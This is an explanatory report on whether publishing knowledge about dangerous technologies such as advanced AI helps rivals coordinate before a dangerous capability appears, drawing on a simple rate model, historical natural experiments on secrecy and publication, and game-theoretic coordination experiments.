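# Does sharing knowledge more widely help humanity coordinate before dangerous capabilities appear?

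## What is the dilemma?

Some technologies can do more harm than any one country or company could contain. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are established examples, and many researchers now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists often understand how such a technology might work years before anyone can build it, so they have to decide in the meantime what to publish and what to keep to themselves. Scientists usually publish their results so that others can check them and build on them, but when the technology is dangerous, those results could also help someone develop it.

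But wider knowledge can also help people agree on limits. People cannot agree to limit something they have never heard of, and they rarely accept burdensome limits on something they do not believe is real. A weapons treaty or a safety rule shared by rival companies requires many people to understand roughly the same danger at roughly the same time.

### Two clocks

The question is whether the relevant actors coordinate before somebody, anywhere, first gains the dangerous capability. Coordinating means agreeing to restrain the technology or make it safe, and keeping to the agreement well enough to matter. Sharing knowledge may bring both events sooner, so evidence about only one of them settles little. An advocate of openness may be right that publicity led to a treaty, and an advocate of secrecy may be right that a published paper shortened a weapons programme by two years, without either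 yet knowing whether the sharing helped.

How much coordination would be enough is debatable. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* sets the threshold at collective judgement, coordination and institutional steering good enough that humanity could remove most of the existential risk it creates for itself (the risk of extinction or of some comparable and permanent loss), possibly forever. An agreement about a single technology would take much less coordination, but it would relieve the time pressure only for that technology.

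In late 2024, a user called AtillaYasar wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, that broader discussion and sharing "gives more coordination but risks world-ending discoveries being found before coordination saves us" (*All of AtillaYasar's Comments + Replies*). AtillaYasar meant this as the rough gist of a longer post, and admitted to having found the underlying question too difficult to think about.

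AtillaYasar had built software that helps a person work with a language model, and could not decide whether to release it. *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* bases the case for release on the fact that clumsy interfaces hide much of what a model can do. The gap between what a model can do with a good interface and what it does with existing ones is an overhang, unused potential that people can realise suddenly once they invest in it. While the gap lasts, public discussion lags behind what models can do (AtillaYasar calls this "discourse lag"), and anyone trying to change policy or found an institution has to argue from systems that look weaker than they are. Giving the public better tools would close the gap.

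Tamsin Leake, another contributor to the forum, guessed in reply that the harm from people who conclude that AI is powerful and that they should build some outweighs the good from people who conclude that they should fear it. On this view, one strong enough builder could cause a catastrophe, so the people who want restraint have to stop every builder. Leake also thought that if nobody advertises how powerful AI is, the people who work it out for themselves will tend to be more careful. AtillaYasar answered that AI's potential will come out anyway, and all at once, leaving people no chance to prepare. Leake agreed that it would come out but still wanted to delay it.

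Neither of them measured either effect. AtillaYasar conceded one example that supports Leake, OpenAI's o1 model. Its training drew on chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its intermediate steps. AtillaYasar roughly estimated that someone had found this technique about four years earlier by playing with a model. This is an anecdote, but it shows one way open tinkering can unintentionally speed up the discovery of new capabilities.

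The longer post, *ai alignment via civilizational cognitive updates*, went further and proposed maximising the flow of information so that humanity could see what was happening with AI and resolve to deal with it. A reader whom AtillaYasar had tagged objected that more information is not good in itself, just as more cells are not, that social media had already refuted the hope that information alone brings people together, and that denying the trade-off ignores why coordination is hard. A second commenter defended the post over a longer timescale, arguing that sharing speeds up the improvement of both technology and social norms. The printing press was followed by witch burnings but also, much later, by democracy. This argument depends on norms having a long time to improve, which a capability that could end civilisation may not allow. Whether norms improve before such a capability appears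 therefore matters more than the equivalent question did for printing.

AtillaYasar's revised view was more useful than either position. On this view, people need to know where others stand and what they are doing in order to coordinate, but they don't need to know everything others know. For example, one can tell the public that companies are building very powerful AI without telling anyone how to build it.

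### Which knowledge moves which clock

In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) had drawn that line more formally, between technical and strategic information. Technical information is knowledge of how to build a capability, such as research papers, data and source code. Strategic information is knowledge about the situation, such as an organisation's goals, its forecasts and timelines, and who sits on its ethics board. Facts about the capabilities and risks of existing systems are also strategic. Krakovna adopted a judgement from an earlier analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that openness about strategic information probably does good, while openness about technical information may do harm in the long run by intensifying the race to build.

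If strategic and technical information could be separated perfectly, there would be no dilemma. People would publish the strategic information, which speeds up coordination, and keep secret the technical information, which speeds up dangerous capabilities. Krakovna saw room to publish some technical information too. She considered papers and data less dangerous than code, because a reader often cannot rebuild a working system from a paper. She also suggested that developers might publish the code that specifies a system's goal and withhold the code that achieves it.

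The line does not hold perfectly, for reasons given in an older paper, Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sets aside false information, though that also does plenty of damage. Three of the many types of hazard it lists describe how knowledge of a dangerous technology spreads.

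A data hazard is a risk created by spreading specific data. Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, technical information that reduces the work needed to make the pathogen.

An idea hazard needs no specifics. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, since the team can work out the details. Bostrom added that showing something is possible, without explaining how, also counts, because a rival who knows it can be done is more likely to try it and succeed. This blurs the distinction between technical and strategic information. News that another country's bomb works is strategic information that diplomats need, but it also tells weapons designers that such a bomb can be built.

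The attention hazard is less obvious. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among many possible methods. If a country's defence experts focus their public discussions on viral attacks, they show that person where to look, even if every fact they mention is already in print. Bostrom noted that the better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. So "it was public anyway" is a weaker justification than it sounds, and even a warning, which is clearly strategic information, can speed up the discovery of a dangerous capability.

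None of this is a case for silence. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can hurt, but he left open how common or serious those harms are compared with the benefits. He also pointed out that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that there is something worth finding. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

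### A small model

A little arithmetic can show the simple structure of this trade-off. The model below is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that coordination arrives at a constant rate *c* per year and dangerous discovery at a constant rate *d* per year, each independent of the other. A rate of 0.05 means an average wait of twenty years, and a rate of 0.10 an average wait of ten. For coordination to win the race at time *t*, neither event may have happened before *t*, which has probability e^(−(*c*+*d*)*t*), and coordination must then arrive, which it does at rate *c*. Adding this up over all possible times gives

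P(coordination first) = ∫₀^∞ *c* e^(−(*c*+*d*)*t*) d*t* = *c* / (*c* + *d*).

With *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.10 the chance is 0.05/0.15, or 33%.

Suppose an act of sharing multiplies the coordination rate by *a* and the discovery rate by *b*. The chance that coordination comes first becomes *ac*/(*ac* + *bd*). The odds were *c* to *d* and are now *ac* to *bd*. Sharing has multiplied them by *a*/*b*, so it helps exactly when *a* exceeds *b*.

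| Case | Coordination rate per year | Discovery rate per year | Chance that coordination comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further sharing | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Sharing with *a* = 2, *b* = 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 43% |
| Sharing with *a* = 1.2, *b* = 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 29% |

In the second row, sharing shortens the average wait for the discovery, taken alone, from ten years to under eight, but it is still the right choice in this model. In the third row, sharing is a mistake even though it brings coordination closer.

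The test doesn't depend on the starting rates *c* and *d*, so two people who disagree about how soon a dangerous technology will arrive can still agree on whether a given disclosure helps, provided they agree about *a* and *b*. The starting rates do affect how much difference sharing makes. If the odds begin at 1 to 50, the favourable sharing in the second row raises the chance only from about 2% to about 3%.

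Both multipliers are measured against what would have happened without the disclosure. If another group was going to publish the same method next month, publishing it today hardly brings the discovery forward, so *b* stays close to 1 however important the method is.

### Where the model is too simple

Leake's point about the single strong builder fits the model only in part. The discovery rates of independent teams add together. Five teams that would each succeed at a rate of 0.02 a year make up the 0.10 used above. If publicity draws in a sixth team of the same strength, the total rises to 0.12, so *b* is 1.2 even though nobody has learned anything new about methods. Willingness to coordinate doesn't add up this way, because another government ready to sign is of limited use while one capable government refuses. So there is some reason to expect untargeted publicity to speed up discovery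 more easily than coordination, though this is no guide to the size of the difference.

The assumption that coordination and discovery proceed independently is harder to defend. Coordination may depend on people seeing the capability, or some early and survivable form of it, which was the sound part of AtillaYasar's case for release. Suppose that serious talks can't start until there is a convincing demonstration, and that one occurs unprompted at a rate of 0.20 a year. The demonstration must then come before discovery of the dangerous capability, and the talks must also succeed before discovery, so the chance of coordinating in time falls to (0.20/0.30) × (0.05/0.15), about 22%. A deliberate public demonstration today removes the first wait and restores the 33%. It would be worth making even if it sped up discovery, as long as *b* stayed below 1.75. Disclosure can help here without making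 the talks themselves go any faster, so simply comparing *a* with *b* gives the wrong answer.

Agreements also collapse, which weakens the case for sharing. If every agreement eventually fails, the dangerous capability will appear sooner or later, so the sensible measure is how long it takes. If discovery stops completely while an agreement holds and resumes at the old rate when it breaks, the world spends an average of 1/*d* years outside any agreement before the capability appears, and enters an average of *c*/*d* agreements. With the original rates and agreements that last five years, the wait is ten years plus half an agreement, or 12.5 years. With the favourable sharing from the table, where *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.3, it drops to about 11.5 years, so sharing brings the danger closer. If agreements last twenty years instead, the same sharing lengthens the wait from 20 years to about 23. Sharing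 makes no difference to the wait when agreements last a little over eight and a half years. How long agreements are likely to last therefore matters as much as how soon people reach them.

The discovery rate, too, depends on more than what people publish. Bostrom considered a country that is already far ahead in military technology and keeps inventing. It may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond the enemy's level, and secrets may leak faster as the gap widens. New generations would then add little to its lead, and both sides would get more destructive weapons sooner. He suggested that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. If he is right, a laboratory that does research but publishes nothing still brings dangerous capabilities closer, and deciding whether to do the research comes before deciding whether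 to share it, and matters more.

Finally, the model includes only the order of events and treats all years alike. A year gained shortly before a dangerous discovery, when researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous, may be more useful than a year gained decades earlier. The right amount of sharing could then change over time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, held a version of this view in the company's early days. In an email that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted, he wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, for recruitment, but that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI.

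## How much does sharing knowledge speed up discovery?

To compare *a* with *b*, we need to know how much sooner sharing something leads to a dangerous discovery. In the small model, this counterfactual speed-up is slight when others were about to publish the same thing. But sharing even a minor trick may bring a dangerous discovery much sooner if nobody else would have thought of it for twenty years.

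Saving time on one step doesn't always shorten the whole project. Suppose a rival building a weapon needs nine years to make a new material and five years to design a trigger (the numbers are invented). If the rival works on both at once, publishing the trigger design saves no time, because the material still takes nine years. If one team must do the two jobs in sequence, publishing the design saves five years.

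When a disclosure shortens the wait for a discovery, we can convert the time saved into a value of *b*. If the average wait is ten years, saving four months raises the discovery rate by about 3%, and saving three years raises it by about 43%. Almost any gain in coordination would outweigh a saving of four months, but it would take a large gain to outweigh three years.

### What others would have found anyway

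People often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They concluded that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, somebody will probably put them together.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern and that discoveries with a single discoverer need explaining. Scientists who see a rival's paper usually abandon their own unfinished version, so historians find one discoverer where there would soon have been two. If Merton was right, lists like the one from 1922 leave out many cases where someone else was close behind.

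Repeated discoveries support the view that most discoveries would come anyway, but they don't show how soon. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists didn't arrive at them again until 1900. With a dangerous technology, a gap of one month and a gap of thirty-four years call for opposite decisions about publishing. A list of repeated discoveries also can't show what share of all discoveries are repeated, because it leaves out those made only once.

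Software flaws allow a more direct measurement, because people who hold a stock of secret ones can watch for others finding them. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't repaired. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart analysed more than 200 of these flaws, using data from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, other people had found 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after fourteen years, the longest interval the data allowed.

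In a separate calculation, Ablon and Bogart found that a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. But a quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half, another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years, and no characteristic of a flaw indicated how long it would stay unknown. The average is therefore little help to someone deciding whether to keep a particular flaw secret.

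Taken at face value, the rediscovery rates suggest that secrecy can work for years, and that publishing a flaw tells attackers something they would not have found soon. But *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a Lawfare commentary on how the US government decides which flaws to disclose, cautioned that the dataset was small and possibly unusual, and that it recorded flaws that became public. The figures therefore leave out intelligence services that find flaws and keep them secret, which are the kind of rival that matters most.

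Even an accurate rediscovery rate would describe particular flaws rather than the ability to break into a computer, since an attacker who never finds one flaw may find another that works just as well. The same is true of other technologies that can reach the same result in several ways. Rivals might take twenty years to rediscover a laboratory's exact method but match its results within a year using a different one, so a low rediscovery rate can make secrecy look more useful than it is.

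### When the journals stopped coming

Another kind of evidence comes from historical accidents that cut people off from knowledge or suddenly gave them more of it. Economists call these natural experiments because some researchers lose or gain access for reasons unrelated to their own work and can then be compared with the rest.

The First World War separated scientists in the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies) from those in Britain, France and later the United States. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) reconstructs the break from library stamps, conference records and the references in scientific papers. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500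 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

Citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to work from home. Iaria and colleagues concluded that scientists probably didn't know about the newer work. Hostility alone would likely have reduced citations to the enemy's prewar research too, but those didn't fall disproportionately.

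Iaria and colleagues measured the damage to research by comparing fields that had depended on foreign work to different degrees. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the Central Powers, compared with 6% for American biologists. The researchers followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared each scientist's yearly output after 1914 with the same person's earlier output. They removed changes shared by all scientists in a given year, then tested whether output fell further in the fields that had relied more on the enemy's best work.

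American biochemists published an estimated 33% fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if they had fared like American biologists. Italian physicists, who relied unusually heavily on research from enemy countries, published an estimated 55% fewer than they would have in a field that drew all its leading research from home. Scientists who depended on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

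The effect came mainly from a small amount of very good research. It was at least twice as large for scientists who relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who relied on the top 3% or 5%. The drop in the number of papers published was also five to fifteen times as large for scientists with above-average output before the break as for the rest. The people most likely to build a dangerous technology first are probably strong researchers working from the best recent results, so withholding a few outstanding papers might slow them more than withholding many ordinary ones.

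War disrupts science in other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tried to rule these out as explanations. The results held when they allowed for different changes in each camp and field, when they controlled for war deaths, and when they left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work. But they could not separate the effect of losing journals from the effect of losing conferences, visits and personal contacts, which stopped at the same time. The 33% therefore measures the effect of losing a whole scientific community, not the effect of withholding a paper.

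### Secret patents and early ones

Governments have also withheld individual inventions. From July 1940 the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the Second World War, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the orders at once at the end of November 1945.

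Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study the effects of secrecy. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with open patents of the same type and year, and checked whether the difference depended on when the inventor had applied. The comparison alone couldn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because officials had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret. Those patents eventually collected more than one and a half times as many citations as the open ones.

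The difference appeared only among inventors and firms that had no research contract with the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, not across all the patents. For those without contracts, a secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one later citation than a secret patent from 1940. Contractors may have escaped the effect because they could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. Gross found no such pattern for patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, which makes it more likely that secrecy itself was responsible.

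The loss was temporary. Inventions that followed three or four years later cited patents with shorter secrecy more often, but the gap faded among still later inventions. Gross interpreted this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than permanently forgotten ideas. In the small model's terms, secrecy delayed the work that built on these inventions but did not prevent it.

Gross also found signs that the secrecy orders kept information from spreading. He tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents in other patents and in millions of scanned books. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed high. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues for 1944 and 1946, while about one in ten comparable terms from other patents did.

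Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Those that received many secrecy orders tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross couldn't be sure that these firms had stopped inventing there, since some may only have stopped applying for patents. He counted the change as a cost, and for most inventions it is. But if people want to delay a technology, driving inventors into other fields could be secrecy's most useful effect.

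In 2000, a new American law made the patent office start publishing most applications 18 months after filing. Until then, it had published them only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing. In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2022), Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared 316,563 American applications with European applications for the same inventions. The European office had always published at 18 months, so the European applications showed what would have happened without the American change.

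After the law took effect, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, relative to their twins, and the average wait for those citations fell by 25 to 29%. Patents were published about two years earlier according to the working paper, and about one and a half years earlier according to the journal version (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023). The citation figures probably understate the effect of disclosure, because American inventors could already have read the European twins. The effects were larger when Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, which are harder for most Americans to read.

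A summary for CEPR, a network of economists, uses Thomas Edison's light bulb to illustrate what readers gain from publication. Edison tried two thousand materials before he found a good filament, and his patent showed everyone else which one worked. Publication can save other people from repeating the failed attempts as well as the final step.

### Would inventors still invent?

Openness could also slow discovery, if people invest less in research because rivals can copy the results and reduce their profits. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated this as the main uncertainty about the medium term. But openness also reduces duplicated work, a company that publishes an idea still has a head start in using it, and able researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom doubted that anyone could say in general whether requiring openness would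 speed up or slow down technical progress.

Hegde and colleagues found that research spending rose by about 4% at firms whose disclosure the American law had sped up by about an additional 16 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed early publication because they expected it to discourage inventors. However, the firms still had patents, which stop rivals from using an invention they have read about. An AI company that publishes a training method without patenting it gives up more, so it might react differently.

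Bostrom also argued that openness is more likely to speed progress when one organisation chooses it than when a rule requires it of everyone. If a single laboratory publishes more than is good for its profits, other companies keep most of their reasons to invest. He still thought the immediate effect of opening up existing AI research would be small, since so much was already public in 2016.

Adding up the estimated effects of single disclosures doesn't show how much a custom of publishing speeds up a field. A laboratory may truthfully say that its next paper will make little difference, because someone else would publish the same thing within months. But if the other laboratories reason the same way, they all publish, and the field moves as fast as full openness allows. The First World War cut scientists off from the work of an entire camp, which set research back far more than the loss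 of any one paper could have.

### From ordinary innovation to one dangerous capability

In all of these natural experiments, access to knowledge led to more work that built on it. They don't provide a value for *b*, because they measured the number of papers and patents rather than the date of a discovery. A field that produces a third fewer papers might take 50% longer to reach a particular result, or hardly any longer if the missing papers were about something else.

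The timing of a discovery depends on the leading group, and average effects are weak evidence about that group. The studies by Gross and by Hegde and colleagues measured how far inventions spread to other inventors, most of whom were far from building the most dangerous thing in their field. The leading group may need little help from outsiders, in which case publication mostly helps those further back. The large losses among productive scientists after 1914 suggest instead that leaders lose the most when good work stops reaching them, although those scientists were working on thousands of separate problems.

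Governments and large companies can also spend money to make up for knowledge that others keep secret. If they believe a capability will decide who wins a war or dominates an industry, they can pay several teams to try different methods at once, which an ordinary firm choosing its next product rarely does. Secrecy would then raise their costs and perhaps delay them, but the delay could be shorter than it was for ordinary inventors.

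In other cases the delay could be longer. A firm that lacks one patent can often design around it, but a weapon may depend on one unusual insight. Gross left the patents of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, out of his sample because they stayed secret after 1945 and were unlike the rest in other ways. That was right for his comparison, but it removed the inventions most like the dangerous technologies considered here. It would be unwise to apply his 15%, or any other figure from these papers, directly to those technologies.

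### Knowing that it works

In AI, followers often get less information than a patent would give them, because a company announces what a new system can do but keeps the method secret. Even the announcement can help a rival, as Bostrom's concept of an idea hazard explains. Suppose a company thinks a line of research has a one in ten chance of working, would cost $20 million and would be worth $100 million if it worked. The expected return is $10 million, so the company doesn't pursue it. Then a competitor announces that the research works. The company now puts its chances at eight in ten, which raises the expected return to $80 million, so it starts work without having learned any technical details.

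Knowing that a result is possible also helps researchers after they have started work. They can treat each failure as a mistake to correct, when they might otherwise have taken it as a reason to stop. Published test scores give them a target and a way to check whether they have reached it. Physicists had to weigh similar effects when they argued in 1939 and 1940 over whether to publish research on nuclear fission.

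But followers may already have been working toward the same idea, as the history of chain-of-thought prompting suggests. OpenAI staff discussed the technique before training GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI at the time, reports that people outside the company independently found it several times within two months of the model's release. It did not spread then, which Christiano attributes to few people having access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. It became widely known only after Google researchers published a paper on it in January 2022.

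AtillaYasar had treated this technique as an example of how open tinkering speeds up capabilities. If Christiano's account is right, no single tinkerer made much difference, since several had the idea almost as soon as there was a model to try it on, and the technique was held back by a shortage of good models and of people who could use them. Publishing the idea a year earlier might have spread it faster, but could hardly have made the first discovery happen sooner. Christiano gives the example from memory, without a count, and uses it to argue for sharing more about what AI systems can do, so he is not a neutral source.

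Access to the model mattered more than knowledge of the prompting technique. Anyone with GPT-3 could find the technique by experimenting, so releasing a model also discloses, in effect, the simple methods its users are likely to find. Keeping such a method secret while selling access to the model may protect a company very little.

OpenAI withheld most of the details of how it trained o1, which it released as a preview in September 2024, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. It explained in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the model reason at length before answering. It also reported that results improved with more training and more time to reason. A little over four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable results on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek let anyone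 download R1 and described how it had trained the model.

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, so keeping the recipe secret didn't protect OpenAI's lead for long. The case is weaker evidence that an announcement is all a capable rival needs, as some people claim, because DeepSeek was already training models to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning before o1 appeared. In February 2024 it had published the training algorithm it later used for R1. DeepSeek might have reached R1 at about the same time without any news from OpenAI, or the news might have persuaded it to put far more effort into a method it was only exploring.

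To tell whether OpenAI's announcement in September 2024 sped up R1, we would need to know how DeepSeek's plans and spending changed that month. If its researchers changed course then, the announcement brought R1 closer. If they carried on as before, R1 is another case of independent discovery. OpenAI had also been working on its method for some time before announcing it, so the four months between the announcement and R1 leave out the period when rivals had neither the method nor public confirmation that it existed.

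### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared many models and estimated in May 2026 that the best open models took about four months to match the abilities of the best closed ones. Anybody can download and run an open model, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's computers and users reach it over the internet.

A lag this short limits the benefit of secrecy. A developer that keeps its model and methods to itself can expect other people to have something similar within months, and to be able to copy and modify it as they like. The short lag also limits the harm publication can do. If open developers will match a capability in four months anyway, giving them the full method on the first day brings their version forward by at most four months. This limit is rough, because four months is an average and some capabilities may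 take much longer to match. Developers can also tune their models to do well on public tests, which could make the real gap wider than the scores suggest.

The four-month lag reflects more than the effect of publication. Developers of open models catch up by reading papers, but also by hiring people from other companies, buying more chips, doing their own research and training their models on closed models' answers. If they catch up mostly through their own research, closed companies could stop publishing and the gap would hardly change. If they depend on papers, leaks and other models' answers, stricter secrecy might stretch the gap to a year or more. Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing periods when companies published different amounts while chips, money and talent stayed about the same, and AI has had no such periods.

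The lag also measures how long everyone else takes to match a capability after the leading laboratory develops it. For a danger that needs many users, such as widespread fraud, the date on which an open model appears may be the one that matters. But if a single developer could cause the catastrophe, the danger begins when the leading laboratory succeeds, and we can infer almost nothing from a four-month lag about how much sooner that laboratory succeeded by reading other people's work.

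## How does shared knowledge help people coordinate, and when does it hinder them?

Whether a disclosure helps also depends on *a*, the amount by which it speeds up coordination. Nobody has measured *a* for a real dangerous technology. Much of the evidence comes from game theory and laboratory experiments in which students play for small sums. This evidence is more useful for understanding how knowledge helps people act together than for estimating how much it would help governments or companies.

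Rivals who want to restrain a technology together must first learn that it is dangerous. Each must also know that the others have learned this, because there may be little point in holding back alone. Once they agree, each needs a way to check that the others are complying. A single disclosure rarely meets all three needs. If every government separately receives the same confidential report, they all learn about the danger, but none knows what the others have read. A speech at the United Nations solves that problem, since everyone in the hall can see who else is listening, but it doesn't let anyone inspect a rival's laboratory.

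### Knowing that others know

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous AI system. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 10 (the numbers are invented). A company that goes ahead gets 6 whatever the other does. A company that holds back while the other goes ahead gets nothing. A company can therefore expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to hold back too.

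Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave and catch a hare. If both companies hold back, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both race. Both would rather hold back together, but that doesn't give either a reason to expect the other to hold back. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* makes this point about the principle that players choose the stable outcome that is best for everyone. The principle describes what people do without explaining why.

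Two companies can end up racing even when both privately know the danger. Suppose a company will race if it hasn't read a certain study of the danger or if it expects the other company to race. Companies A and B have both read the study in private. If A thinks B hasn't read it, A expects B to race and so races too. If A learns that B has read it but that B still thinks A hasn't, A expects B to race in response to the race it expects from A, so A races as well. Further private messages can just move the doubt one step back.

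Common knowledge removes the doubt because everyone knows about the danger, knows that the others know, knows that the others know this too, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis analysed the idea in *Convention* (1969) and showed how one openly visible event can produce it. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used it to explain public ceremonies and why some companies pay extra to advertise during very popular broadcasts. Viewers of a Super Bowl advertisement learn about a product and also learn that millions of others have just heard of it, which matters for products that people want only if others have them.

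No one can think through endless layers of who knows what others know. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that people track a few layers and treat a public event as if it supplied the rest. Participants in its two studies reasoned this way, though they sometimes assumed more shared knowledge than they should have.

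In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested whether people coordinate more when they know what their partner knows. Participants played merchants who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they got only if the partner also chose to work together. When a messenger told participants about the opportunity and they had no reason to think their partner knew, about 15% tried to work together. When they learned that their partner knew too, about half tried. When a loudspeaker announced the opportunity to both, about 85% did.

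The loudspeaker gave people no new information about the profits, but it raised cooperation by roughly 35 percentage points just by making the information public. This is good evidence that publishing a warning can achieve something that sending it privately to the same people can't. But the merchants had no history of rivalry and nothing to gain by letting each other down, so the effect could be much smaller between hostile governments.

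Public events can also coordinate people on the worse outcome. De Freitas and colleagues mention bank runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect everyone else to. In the stag hunt above, a public announcement that convinces both companies a race has begun would make them race, even if each had been willing to hold back. So a campaign that publicises both how dangerous AI is and how determined its builders are to continue could make restraint harder.

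### Checking what others do

Now suppose a company that races while its rival holds back gets 12 instead of 6. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, although both companies would do better if neither raced than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and common knowledge doesn't solve it, because each company can be certain that the other understands the danger and still expect it to race.

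Inspections can solve this problem. Suppose they give each company a chance *q* of catching a cheat early enough to start racing too, in which case both end up with 6. Cheating is then worth 12(1 − *q*) + 6*q* on average, and keeping the agreement is worth 10. The agreement holds if *q* is above one third, so the inspections don't have to be perfect, but without them the agreement fails. In the stag hunt, by contrast, inspections only reassure each side that the other is doing what it already wants to do.

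Whether AI development is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on what the companies believe. A company has reason to cheat on a rival that holds back if it expects the winner to be safe and dominant, but not if it expects a race to end in disaster for everyone, whoever wins. Evidence about the danger can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, if it convinces companies that a lone racer would get 8 rather than 12. Inspections carry a risk because they also reveal rivals' progress, which can change how hard each company races.

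### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

Some experiments come closer to a real catastrophe because everyone loses if the group fails. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), students played in groups of six. Each had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, they all kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability of 90% in ten groups, 50% in another ten and 10% in the last ten.

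Five of the ten groups reached the target when failure carried a 90% risk of losing their remaining money. One did at 50%, and none did at 10%. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If the group failed, a player who had paid nothing could expect to keep €4 on average at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%, so the groups facing the lowest risk were better off not paying. People need to believe a disaster is likely before an agreement that requires sacrifices makes sense to them, which is a reason to publish evidence of the danger. But half the groups facing a 90% risk failed even though they knew how high it was.

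Talking might have helped them. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a similar game in Australia, except that players could propose a group target and pledge contributions. Nine out of ten groups reached a known target of $120. The players, currency and exact penalty were different, so the pledges may not account for the whole improvement. Another experiment, reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, found that communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

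*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment that varied what players knew about the threshold for catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg divided 400 students at a German university into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Each player could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, everyone lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge contributions, but neither was binding.

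In the simplest treatment, the threshold was 150 chips, and a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players had bought their shares, the last player could spend €6 or lose €15, so paying was clearly better. A known threshold therefore turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. As long as the others do their part, each player's contribution decides whether the group is safe, so nobody gains by not contributing.

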